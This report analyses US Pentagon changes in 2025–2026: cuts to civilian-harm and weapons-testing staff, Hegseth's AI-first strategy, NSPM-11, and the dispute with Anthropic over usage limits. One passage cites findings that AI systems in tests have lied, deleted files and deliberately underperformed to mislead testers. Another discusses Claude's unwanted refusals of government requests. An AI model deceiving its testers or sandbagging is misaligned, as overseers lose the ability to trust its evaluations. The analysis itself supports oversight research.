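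The evaluators asked for a plan to comply with the two laws on civilian harm. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied that no plan was needed because the centre still had a full-time staff, which satisfied the law, and that the centre should reflect the current leadership's priorities. Leaders may set priorities within a law, but the evaluators answered that the law also assigns the centre specific tasks, which it needs staff to carry out.

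Wes Bryant, who had led the centre's assessments of civilian harm, was the best-known critic among its staff. He spoke to the Washington Post by name while he still worked at the centre, and lost his job that spring. In The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), he said the Pentagon had kept "a thread of the program" mostly so it could claim to be following the law, and that the remaining staff had almost no influence on operations. A serving official agreed. The annual report is more positive. It says the centre trained 212 people and advised Central Command during the 2025 air campaign in Yemen, but that the campaign ended before the centre could send anyone to help.

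Bryant's case shows how hard it is to prove reprisal. The Intercept described him as forced out after blowing the whistle, but an investigator would have to show that he would have kept his post if he had stayed silent. More than 30 people left the centre that year, and most of them had not spoken to a newspaper.

The centre's smaller staff turned to AI. They added a layer of information about civilians to the Maven Smart System, so that officers planning strikes could see it on the same map as their targets. A serving official told The Intercept that this gave civilians better protection. The centre also built an AI assistant on an Army platform, which in one exercise cut the time that civil affairs staff needed to validate such information by 97 per cent. That figure doesn't show whether the assistant's answers were right, and officers with little time and no specialist to ask are more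 likely to accept whatever it produces.

Congress did not fully accept the cuts. It appropriated $11.6 million for the work in the 2026 budget, although the Pentagon had asked for reductions, according to Just Security. In April 2026, as the war in Iran drew attention to civilian deaths, Colby proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of the original number and the level nine commanders had chosen a year earlier.

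### The operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and gave officials seven days to end its contractors' work. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

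Published estimates of the cut range from about half to three-quarters because they count different things. A defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* put the previous workforce at 94 people, including 12 from the military. Reducing that to the 45 in Hegseth's order is a cut of 52 per cent. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, filled or vacant, which fell from 126 to 30, a cut of 76 per cent. The number of authorised civilian posts later rose to 45, but this figure excludes military staff, whereas the 45 in Hegseth's order includes them.

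GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the audit that Congress requested, also reports the number of programmes on the office's oversight list, which stayed between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Dividing programmes by authorised civilian posts gives a rough but consistent measure of workload.

| | Programmes | Authorised civilian posts | Programmes per post |
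|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 265 | 126 | 2.1 |
| After the order, with the old list | 265 | 30 | 8.8 |
| After the list shrank | 173 | 30 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 173 | 45 | 3.8 |

The load per post therefore rose by about 80 per cent. Without the shorter list and the regained posts, it would have roughly quadrupled. The table leaves out contractors, who had done much of the analysis, and counts administrative posts as if their holders assessed weapons. Only 106 of the original 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Comparing those 106 people with the 45 authorised posts of January 2026 would understate the increase.

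The shorter list made a large difference to workloads, since each of the 45 posts would have had 5.9 programmes if the list had stayed at 265. It shrank for several reasons besides staff shortages. In a detailed account of the audit, Military Times (2026) reported that some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and in some cases the office had decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The last reason is the hardest to judge, because an office with only a quarter of its posts left has to decide that some oversight is unnecessary. In August 2026, legislators were still asking how much of the fall was due to staffing.

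The Army's new rifle, the XM7, was among the programmes that lost operational testing, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. It stayed on the list for live-fire testing only. The test office's latest report had given the rifle, which has a computerised sight, a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

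GAO also looked at the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for prototyping and fielding that skips many of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these efforts. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 efforts. The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, feared that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

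This part of the audit probably matters most for AI. Many AI tools are overseen only because the office chooses to oversee them, and an order to drop whatever the law does not require affects that voluntary oversight most. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although the office set up new units for cyber and space and restored their staff faster than those of most other units.

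The action officers told GAO that they now had more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. For about two months they could not reach the central store of test data, because Hegseth's order had stopped the work of the contractor that managed it. They had also lost some of the secure rooms where they could read classified material. The order abolished the posts of the office's deputy directors, whose rank, roughly equal to that of a two-star general, had helped them when they argued with the armed services.

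GAO reported that the officers believed these changes raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The audit found no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. That is some reassurance, but only a year had passed, and there were fewer of the people most likely to document such a fault.

### The case for cutting, and the replies

Hegseth argues first that the testing office duplicates other work. The armed services already run operational tests, and contractors and programme offices test before that. Each further reviewer can ask for another plan or trial, and none of them bears the consequences of the delay. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that the cuts would return the testing office to what the law intended and show greater trust in the services.

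Delay can also kill people, because troops waiting for a new system have to fight with the old one. In November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying and said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the department should accept more failed or imperfect purchases so that troops face less danger in battle.

As an invented example, suppose that independent tests would delay a new radio jammer by a year, and that keeping the old one in use would lead to two more deaths a month, or 24 in total. If there is a one in ten chance that the new jammer has a hidden flaw that would kill 100 people before anyone found it, skipping the tests would cause ten expected deaths. The department should then field the jammer now, and a tester who insisted on waiting would make troops less safe. If the chance is three in ten, the expected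 deaths rise to 30, and the department should wait for the tests.

Somebody has to know whether the chance is one in ten or three in ten, and finding out is the tester's job. A Secretary who reads a bad report and fields the weapon anyway has accepted a risk. If the shortfall is undocumented, nobody has accepted it, and the department cannot tell whether it has traded acquisition risk for operational risk or added to both. Feaver's argument that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong is a good defence of the Secretary's decision, but a poor one when the shortfall was never documented.

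Cutting testers may not speed programmes up either. The law still bars a major weapon from full production until the testing office has reported on it, so a programme may now have to wait for an overworked action officer. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the cuts could slow programmes down, and asked how the Pentagon would now test AI and autonomous systems. GAO supported part of Hegseth's diagnosis in December 2025, when it found that the department's policies for most weapons spending largely failed to involve testers early or to test in short cycles. But that finding is a reason to bring testers in sooner, which requires enough staff.

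The $300 million saving is hard to check. Even at $250,000 a post, abolishing 96 civilian posts would save about $24 million, so most of the saving must have come from contractors and other spending. In August 2026 members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth for the analysis behind the figure, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). They wrote that as of May the department had given no justification for the reorganisation. It had also missed a deadline to report to Congress on the effects. Congress, under Republican majorities, had passed a law requiring the department to request enough money for the office to do its duties.

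### The AI office moves down

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the AI office under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. It had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary since 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion". It said Feinberg aimed to deliver AI faster by putting strategy, development and use under one official.

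Critics of the move mostly complained that it would slow AI adoption. Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, thought troops would take it as a sign that AI was not a priority. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), who had both held senior posts under Biden, argued in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that a research office would treat working tools as experiments and subject them to slower budget procedures. Andrew Mapes, the AI office's acting deputy head, answered in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent and freed his staff from running their own business office.

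Neither side offered a measurement. For someone with a safety concern, the change added one more official between the Responsible AI staff and the Deputy Secretary, and that official's main job is also to deliver technology. The loss is modest because the staff already had little power. The move is better evidence of a reorganisation for speed than of hostility to safety work.

### New rules for complaints

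On September 30 Hegseth told hundreds of generals and admirals that the inspector general process had been "weaponized, putting complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat", as Reuters reported in ThePrint. He signed a memorandum the same day. Its terms appear in a critical letter from the House Oversight Democrats (2025):

- Someone must assess within seven working days whether a complaint is credible.
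- Investigators must update the subject of the complaint every 14 days, including on their next steps.
- Complaints about events more than a year old need compelling new evidence.
- Promotions and postings generally continue during an investigation.
- Officials must identify people who repeatedly file complaints without credible evidence.

The changes responded to a real problem. Some current and former officials told Reuters that people do use complaints to settle scores, and a slow inquiry can end an innocent officer's career. In Nextgov/FCW's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025), Faith Williams of POGO said the early assessment and regular updates could be useful, but she objected to the assumption that many complainants were malicious. The House Democrats warned that telling suspects about an investigator's next steps would let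 them destroy evidence or pressure witnesses.

Accounts differ on whether Hegseth ended anonymous complaints to inspectors general. The Associated Press reported that he had, in the Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*. The House letter places that change in a separate memorandum on equal opportunity complaints, and the official account from Air University also links his phrase "No more anonymous complaints" to that memorandum. The House letter is probably right, because it covers both documents. Anonymous reports may still carry less weight than before. Hegseth has defined credible evidence as "attributable or corroborated information", and former military lawyers told Task & Purpose that this could hamper inquiries that begin with an anonymous tip.

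The rules seem to have been written for personal misconduct, and they suit technical complaints badly. An investigator can establish within a week whether a colonel attended a party. To check the complaint of the imagery analyst who found 60 false marks among 200, the investigator would have to obtain the images, check her labels and compare the results with the contract, and the programme office holds most of that material. If the model fails again in the next valley and she reports it again, she starts to look like a repeat complainant. If the programme office hides the problem for more than a year, she has to produce new evidence from files she cannot see. Hegseth also told the services to explore using AI, with human oversight, to meet the deadlines.

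### Removing people and removing functions

Critics often call all these changes a purge, while the administration says they remove functions that slow the military down. The evidence varies by office.

The lawyers' case is the clearest example of removing people for their perceived views. Hegseth kept both posts but said he wanted different people in them. The wider pattern supports this reading, since he had dismissed more than two dozen top officers by September 2026, according to a Washington Post count cited in Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026). Storch was also dismissed, but there is little evidence of which views, if any, were the reason.

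Hegseth removed a function at the test office. He accused no tester of disloyalty, kept the duties that the law requires, and the office later regained some of its posts. The whole department also lost more than 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, about 10 per cent, and GAO found that it had not consistently analysed the effects, as MeriTalk reported. General downsizing can explain why the test office lost some people, but not why it lost three-quarters of its civilian posts. A belief that independent testing delays weapons better explains a cut of that size.

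Civilian-protection staff did not review purchases, so cutting them could not have delivered a weapon sooner. The centre cost $7 million a year, too little for savings to have been the main motive. But its red teams could delay a strike, and Hegseth promised an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". He seems to have objected to what he thought civilian protection stood for. In an NPR interview carried by Central Florida Public Media (2025), Joseph Votel, who led Central Command in Trump's first term, said the work had begun under that administration. By 2025 it had become known as a Biden programme, and eleven commanders could not persuade Hegseth that it helped them fight.

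By July 31, 2026, the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, including those from earlier administrations. Their removal is difficult to explain as a way to bring weapons into service earlier, because the testing behind them was already finished. The legislators asked Hegseth what analysis had led to the decision and when the reports would return.

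## A new AI strategy redefines Responsible AI, 2026

Hegseth's 2025 cuts affected military AI mostly as a side effect, but on January 9, 2026, he addressed it directly in a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026). He ordered every part of the department to become "AI-first" and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" were to lead this effort. One develops AI agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles. Another, GenAI.mil, gives about three million staff access to commercial models. Each project has a single leader who reports progress monthly, and each had to give a first demonstration within six months.

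### What Hegseth ordered

The AI office must arrange with suppliers for the military to be able to deploy the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) within 30 days of public release. The department must treat this as a main criterion when choosing models. Hegseth did not forbid testing during those 30 days, but he set no minimum amount of testing.

The deadline is far from current practice. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that permission to run software on a military network can take 12 to 18 months. They favour speeding up this permission, which covers whether a program endangers the network, but would keep a separate check of whether the model does what its supplier claims. Because the two checks cover different things, they could run at the same time, and a month of testing might then add no delay.

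Hegseth also told the department's research and engineering chief to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Most AI safeguards are department policies, including the autonomous weapons directive, the 2020 ethical principles and the legal review of new weapons. The board could in principle waive parts of these, but it cannot waive the law of war or the statutory requirement for an operational test report before a major weapon enters full production. The memorandum does not specify who sits on the board. The official who set it up also oversees the AI office, which has to deliver models quickly. No public list of the board's waivers seems to exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has removed safeguards or duplicate paperwork.

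Hegseth's sentence about testing is ambiguous, although critics often say that he called testing a "blocker". He wanted to "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, network permissions, testing, contracting and hiring, and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Read strictly, the blockers are whatever gets in the way of testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, but the words "other policies" suggest that testing rules are themselves among the obstacles. He probably did mean that there was too much testing. Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX, he promised a wartime approach to "people and policies that block this progress" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He had also cut the operational test office the previous May.

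The memorandum bars models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from giving objectively truthful answers. Tuning is further training that shapes how a model responds. The AI office had 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity, which is another main criterion for buying models. A benchmark can measure truthfulness where people agree on the answer, such as the range of a missile. It is less clear what a benchmark would measure for a question such as whether a blockade would deter China.

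Ideology is also unlikely to be the main source of false answers. Kane and Chaudhry cited a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may well do better, but a test for political slant would not catch an invented grid reference from any of them. The imagery analyst's tool for finding launchers has no political slant to remove.

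Finally, the acquisition chief had 180 days, until early July, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A good argument for the clause is that a company cannot see the operation in which officers use its model, and voters did not choose the company. But legality is a low standard for a machine. The law of war requires feasible precautions but sets no error rate, so a commander might lawfully rely on a fairly poor model. The clause leaves it to the government's own lawyers and testers to refuse bad uses, and Hegseth had removed two of the most senior lawyers and cut the testing staff.

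A supplier's safeguards can also protect the military from its own staff. Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) described someone on a military network asking a model for help with ransomware. The clause would not cover that request, because it is unlawful, but a supplier that removes refusals to satisfy the contract could also remove the warning that such a request would trigger. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, suggested that companies may need separate military and commercial products. Public tests of the commercial version would then reveal less about the military one.

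One order requires anyone who denies data to the AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. This could help safety staff, because evaluators often wait months for a programme's error logs and the office could use the order to get them. However, Hegseth's stated purpose was to exploit the data, and someone in the office would need time to request the logs.

### One name, two meanings

Hegseth kept the name Responsible AI, but in his speech he defined it as objectively truthful AI, used securely and within the law. Under the 2020 ethical principles behind the original programme, staff were supposed to test a system for its defined uses, understand how it worked and be able to switch it off. A model could meet Hegseth's definition and still mistake logging trucks for missile launchers. The original programme dealt mainly with reliability and human control, while the new definition puts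 more weight on legality and supply security and adds a concern about political slant.

| | What | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Acceptance of suppliers' usage policies | Models may still refuse because of their training |
| Dropped | "Equitable AI" | Hegseth rejected it in his speech, but the strategy does not repeal the 2020 principle by name |
| Kept | The duty to obey the law | Who will object when a use is doubtful |
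| Kept | The autonomous weapons directive | Its overdue revision, and possible waivers |
| Kept | The Responsible AI division, its council and the 2022 plan | Whether they have the staff to do the work |
| Added | The 30-day goal for new models | How much testing fits into it |
| Added | Benchmarks for objectivity | What they measure |
| Added | The "any lawful use" clause | Whether suppliers build separate military versions |
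| Added | The Barrier Removal Board | Which rules it has waived |

The "equitable" principle had required steps to minimise unintended bias. For a targeting model, that could mean checking whether it mistakes farm tools for rifles more often in one province than in another. A tester can still run this check and report the result under reliability, or even objective truth. An experienced tester would probably make that switch easily, but a junior analyst might conclude that they should no longer test for bias at all.

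Both meanings of Responsible AI were still in use in October 2026. GAO described it as the way the department carries out its ethical principles, but also reported Hegseth's clarification. Where the two conflict, Hegseth's meaning probably takes precedence, because he told the AI office to align all existing guidance with the strategy.

Hegseth's definition is much stronger evidence of political influence than an unfilled post or a late document would be, because he announced the change himself and gave his reasons. Staff shortages cannot explain it. Rivalry with China could explain the hurry, but not the objection to "equitable AI".

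### When speed is worth imperfect alignment

Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. Because the passage is about AI, he more likely meant model alignment, or whether models behave as intended, than agreement between offices, which officials sometimes also call alignment. Under either meaning, the two risks he compares vary widely from one use to another.

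Suppose a new model is worth *v* more each month than the model already in use, and that testing it takes *t* months. There is a chance *p* that it has a serious fault that the tests would find, and the fault would do harm *h* before users noticed. Skipping the tests is better when

$$v \times t > p \times h$$

It is easy to overstate *v*, because a unit waiting for the new model still has the old one. The delay deprives it only of the improvement between versions, which is usually worth much less than having AI at all. The harm *h* depends heavily on how soon people discover mistakes and how many decisions rely on the model by then.

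| Use | How mistakes come to light | Is waiting usually the greater risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting contracts, predicting repairs | A reader or mechanic notices | Yes |
| Finding flaws in the department's own software | Engineers can check each flaw | Often, since attackers get new models too |
| Summarising intelligence | Perhaps never, if nobody reads the originals | Only with regular spot checks |
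| Agents that act within command systems | Sometimes only after they have acted | Seldom |
| Proposing targets | Often never | Seldom, unless troops under attack have nothing better |

Plumb and Horowitz made a good case for speed in the first group, arguing that AI can produce contracts in hours instead of weeks, predict maintenance problems and spot supply chain risks early. But Hegseth applied his judgment to all seven projects. Federal News Network reported that one of them is meant to embed AI agents in systems such as Maven, which commanders use to plan strikes.

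Hegseth expected field use to correct mistakes, with feedback "within days not years". That works for mistakes in a contract, because somebody eventually reads it. After a strike on the wrong vehicle, the people who know it was wrong are often dead or have no way to be heard. Barakat, who lost an arm and two friends near Barisha, complained to the US military, which rejected his claim. Unless somebody investigates such complaints, the department may count a mistaken strike as a success. It had already cut most of the staff who were supposed to help prevent and record civilian harm.

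Frequent updates also make errors harder to measure. Suppose the imagery analyst's unit replaces its old detector with a general-purpose model that changes every month. She would have to check about 290 marks from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the share of false marks had fallen from 30 to 20 per cent. Checking her original 200 already took a lot of work, and those results would apply only to a model no longer in use.

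A more unusual risk is scheming by the AI systems themselves. The Washington research institute CNAS (2026) noted that AI systems in test settings have lied, deleted files and deliberately performed badly, and called this a new kind of insider threat. Such behaviour makes faults more likely, which strengthens the case for care. It also weakens the case for relying on a long test before fielding, since a model that performs badly on purpose can mislead its testers. Monitoring after fielding would then matter more than the length of the delay.

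The department has little ability to do either well. Kane and Chaudhry reported that it relies on suppliers' own benchmarks. In the latest public results for Maven, from Army evaluations in 2024, the system identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. They also reported that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the seven projects. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, but he and Kane thought the removal of barriers was overdue. They complained that waivers cannot supply engineers, computing power or usable data.

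### The October 2026 audit

GAO's audit shows that few people were left to apply either meaning of Responsible AI. A 2023 memorandum had authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI division, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the AI office had filled three, according to Bot Mutiny, and did not expect to fill more while it was reorganising. Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the division began to develop clearer testing procedures that spring but then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

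The Responsible AI Working Council, which brings the services and agencies together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including the toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. The lapse began under Biden, whose appointees had promoted Responsible AI, and the meetings resumed under Trump, in the same month that the AI office stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary. Hostility to safety work therefore cannot explain why the council stopped meeting, although the new leadership left it idle for another seven months. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The council still has no charter, and GAO warned that its meetings could lapse again.

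The 2022 plan was also late. By April 2026 the department had finished 35 of its 64 lines of effort, or just under 55 per cent. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this with the department's targets of 56 per cent by the end of fiscal 2024 and 76 per cent a year later. Unless officials had reopened finished work, the department must have missed the first target while Biden was still President. It also counted completed tasks without measuring whether Responsible AI was working.

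GAO asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported the answers:

- Four said that no requirements for the system matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether the system's outputs would be under continuous monitoring after fielding, while seven said they would.
- Four had not identified operational risks, and six had.
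- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities.

Oversight bodies were thus more common than matching requirements, even though a contractor has to meet a requirement and can often ignore a committee. Some obstacles were practical. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said suppliers revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models.

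GAO did not choose the ten at random, so these results are illustrations and not estimates for the 378 known uses. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about one in eight to three in four. The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before the new strategy, so Hegseth's memorandum did not cause the gaps.

The department agreed by email to both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but did not commit to a date. Writing a charter should take little effort, since it has to settle only roles, duties and how often the council meets. Filling seven posts would be better evidence of a change in priorities, because it would cost money and conflict with what the AI office had told GAO about hiring. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out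 older recommendations on its AI workforce and on collaboration.

### Memorandum 11 and the missing office

Trump signed a memorandum on national security AI on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes assurance one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, and accountability. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, while a robust one maintains its performance outside the conditions its makers intended. The launcher-finder was reliable in the desert, but it was not robust, because its performance did not hold up in the forest. People can shape a steerable system's behaviour towards set objectives, and can monitor and correct a controllable one.

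These definitions would give a tester better grounds for a complaint than Hegseth's strategy does. But the memorandum also ends Biden's 2024 memorandum and its guidance, which had prohibited some uses and required rigorous testing before AI was used to estimate civilian casualties. The new memorandum mentions operations that minimise civilian harm as a benefit of AI but does not make anyone responsible for achieving this. A classified annex may contain further limits.

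In the memorandum, assurance also covers control over suppliers. It requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic led to these terms.

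Kane and Chaudhry objected that the memorandum identifies no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. They are partly right, but the memorandum does assign work. The Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to write a joint strategy for managing risk. The Secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence had the same deadline to submit standard methods for testing. The White House also wants a test range, if Congress pays for it.

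However, those officials only write the methods, and nobody is responsible for applying them to a particular model and stopping it if it fails. Agency heads and commanders remain accountable for how their own people use AI. An analyst with bad results would still not know which office could act on them. The choice of the NSA, whose expertise is in codes and computer security, suggests that the methods will deal better with tampering than with cases like the logging trucks. The two writers were wrong that the memorandum requires new models within a month. That goal comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum asks for access "without delay".

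Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum makes AI policy more or less cautious. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) saw a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), took the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of new caution.

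*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments by two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, who both saw value in the memo. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought it treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz found more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry the memo out. His view that the policy is mostly continuous fits the general language on accountability better than it fits the withdrawn prohibitions.

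### What Congress put into law

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, so rules from Congress have become more valuable to people with safety concerns. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 provided for a protected environment in which to test AI, a team drawn from several offices to evaluate models, and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable for AI oversight, a question that Memorandum 11 left open six months later. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department had set up none of the three as of August 2026, and all the deadlines had passed. The act also ordered a university institute for defence AI, but for research and training rather than routine testing.

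Congress had not completed the 2027 act by early December. The Senate committee's draft would write the autonomous weapons directive's judgment standard and review process into law, so the board could not change them. Nguyen wanted Congress to also write in the June memorandum's assurance measures and fund independent evaluation. The three missed deadlines suggest that money and a named official would matter as much as the legal text.

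### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's largest organisational plan is a new command for drones and robots. In April 2026 he planned a smaller version, which the legal blog Inside Government Contracts described as a sub-unified command, one that sits below an existing command. By September 30 he wanted a separate headquarters under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have some of the powers of an armed service and would combine purchasing with operations so that troops and engineers could adapt drones quickly. The target date is October 1, 2027.

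A planning team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule that the team's leaders issued on November 30. They plan to discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but they wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

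The plan might improve safety in one respect. The services are to create career fields for robotics, which could keep operators in the job long enough to become experts. The Army never managed this for its Patriot crews, even after the shootdowns of 2003.

Having the same people buy and use drones is more doubtful. Operators would learn about faults sooner and could have them fixed without a long argument with a distant programme office. But the commander who chose a drone would also report how well it worked, much as the services tested their own weapons before 1983. None of the published milestones covers independent testing. The existing laws and the autonomous weapons directive would still apply, but many cheap drones may never count as major programmes. An outside test would therefore often depend on an operational test office that now has far fewer people.

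### Whether the White House accord reaches military use

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Vice President presented it as proof that the administration would rather work with companies than regulate them.

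The accord seems to affect military use only indirectly, because the reported commitments concern how companies run themselves and set no conditions for officers who use their models. Better controls at a supplier could still help the Pentagon, which relies heavily on suppliers' own evaluations. But an outside auditor would need a clearance to see how a model performs on a classified network, and a company's controls might look excellent even if its model failed in field conditions such as a forest. If suppliers build separate military versions, an audit of the commercial product would cover even less. Banks and Gillibrand's Senate bill would go somewhat further, because it would require large defence AI contractors to report worrying model behaviour within seven days.

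## The dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, 2026

The most public refusal of the "any lawful use" clause came from Anthropic, a San Francisco company. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic would not drop its usage policy's limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

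### From contract to removal order

Relations were good at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always contained the two limits, though by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

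The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
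|---|---|
| January 9 | Hegseth orders the clause into all AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| February 27 | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces that the company is a supply chain risk and bars military contractors from any business with it |
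| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation, citing two statutes |
| March 5 or 6 (accounts differ) | The department's chief information officer orders Claude removed within 180 days |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in both courts |
| March 26 | Lin temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| April 8 | The appeals court declines to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic |
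| September 25 | The appeals court rules for the department |

At the February meeting Hegseth threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential and compelled it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear of the company. The two threats are less contradictory if the department wanted the model but not the terms. Michael's conduct is harder to explain. He called Anthropic a hostile party in a March 2 memorandum, then emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, to say "I think we are very close here".

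### What Anthropic could control

Much of the argument depends on how a company can restrict a model after selling it. Anthropic restricts Claude by training it to refuse some requests, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and having customers agree to a usage policy.

Claude Gov, the version for national security users, worked differently from the commercial product. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, its monitoring software could not block anything and recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. The usage policy was only a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Once the military had installed a model, the company could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government had earlier warned of "backdoors", but in Lin's court it retreated from that argument and conceded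 that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The concern about training is harder to dismiss. Anthropic decides what each new version will refuse, and a military that never accepted a new version would soon have an outdated one. The appeals court's majority wrote that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. In one known case, in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that unwanted refusals happen, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude Gov refused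 soldiers.

The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it for use. These tests can find consistent refusals, but rare ones are difficult to catch. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, a test of 500 requests has about a 60 per cent chance of missing the fault. The same is true of any supplier's model, including one whose maker accepted the clause.

### The department's case

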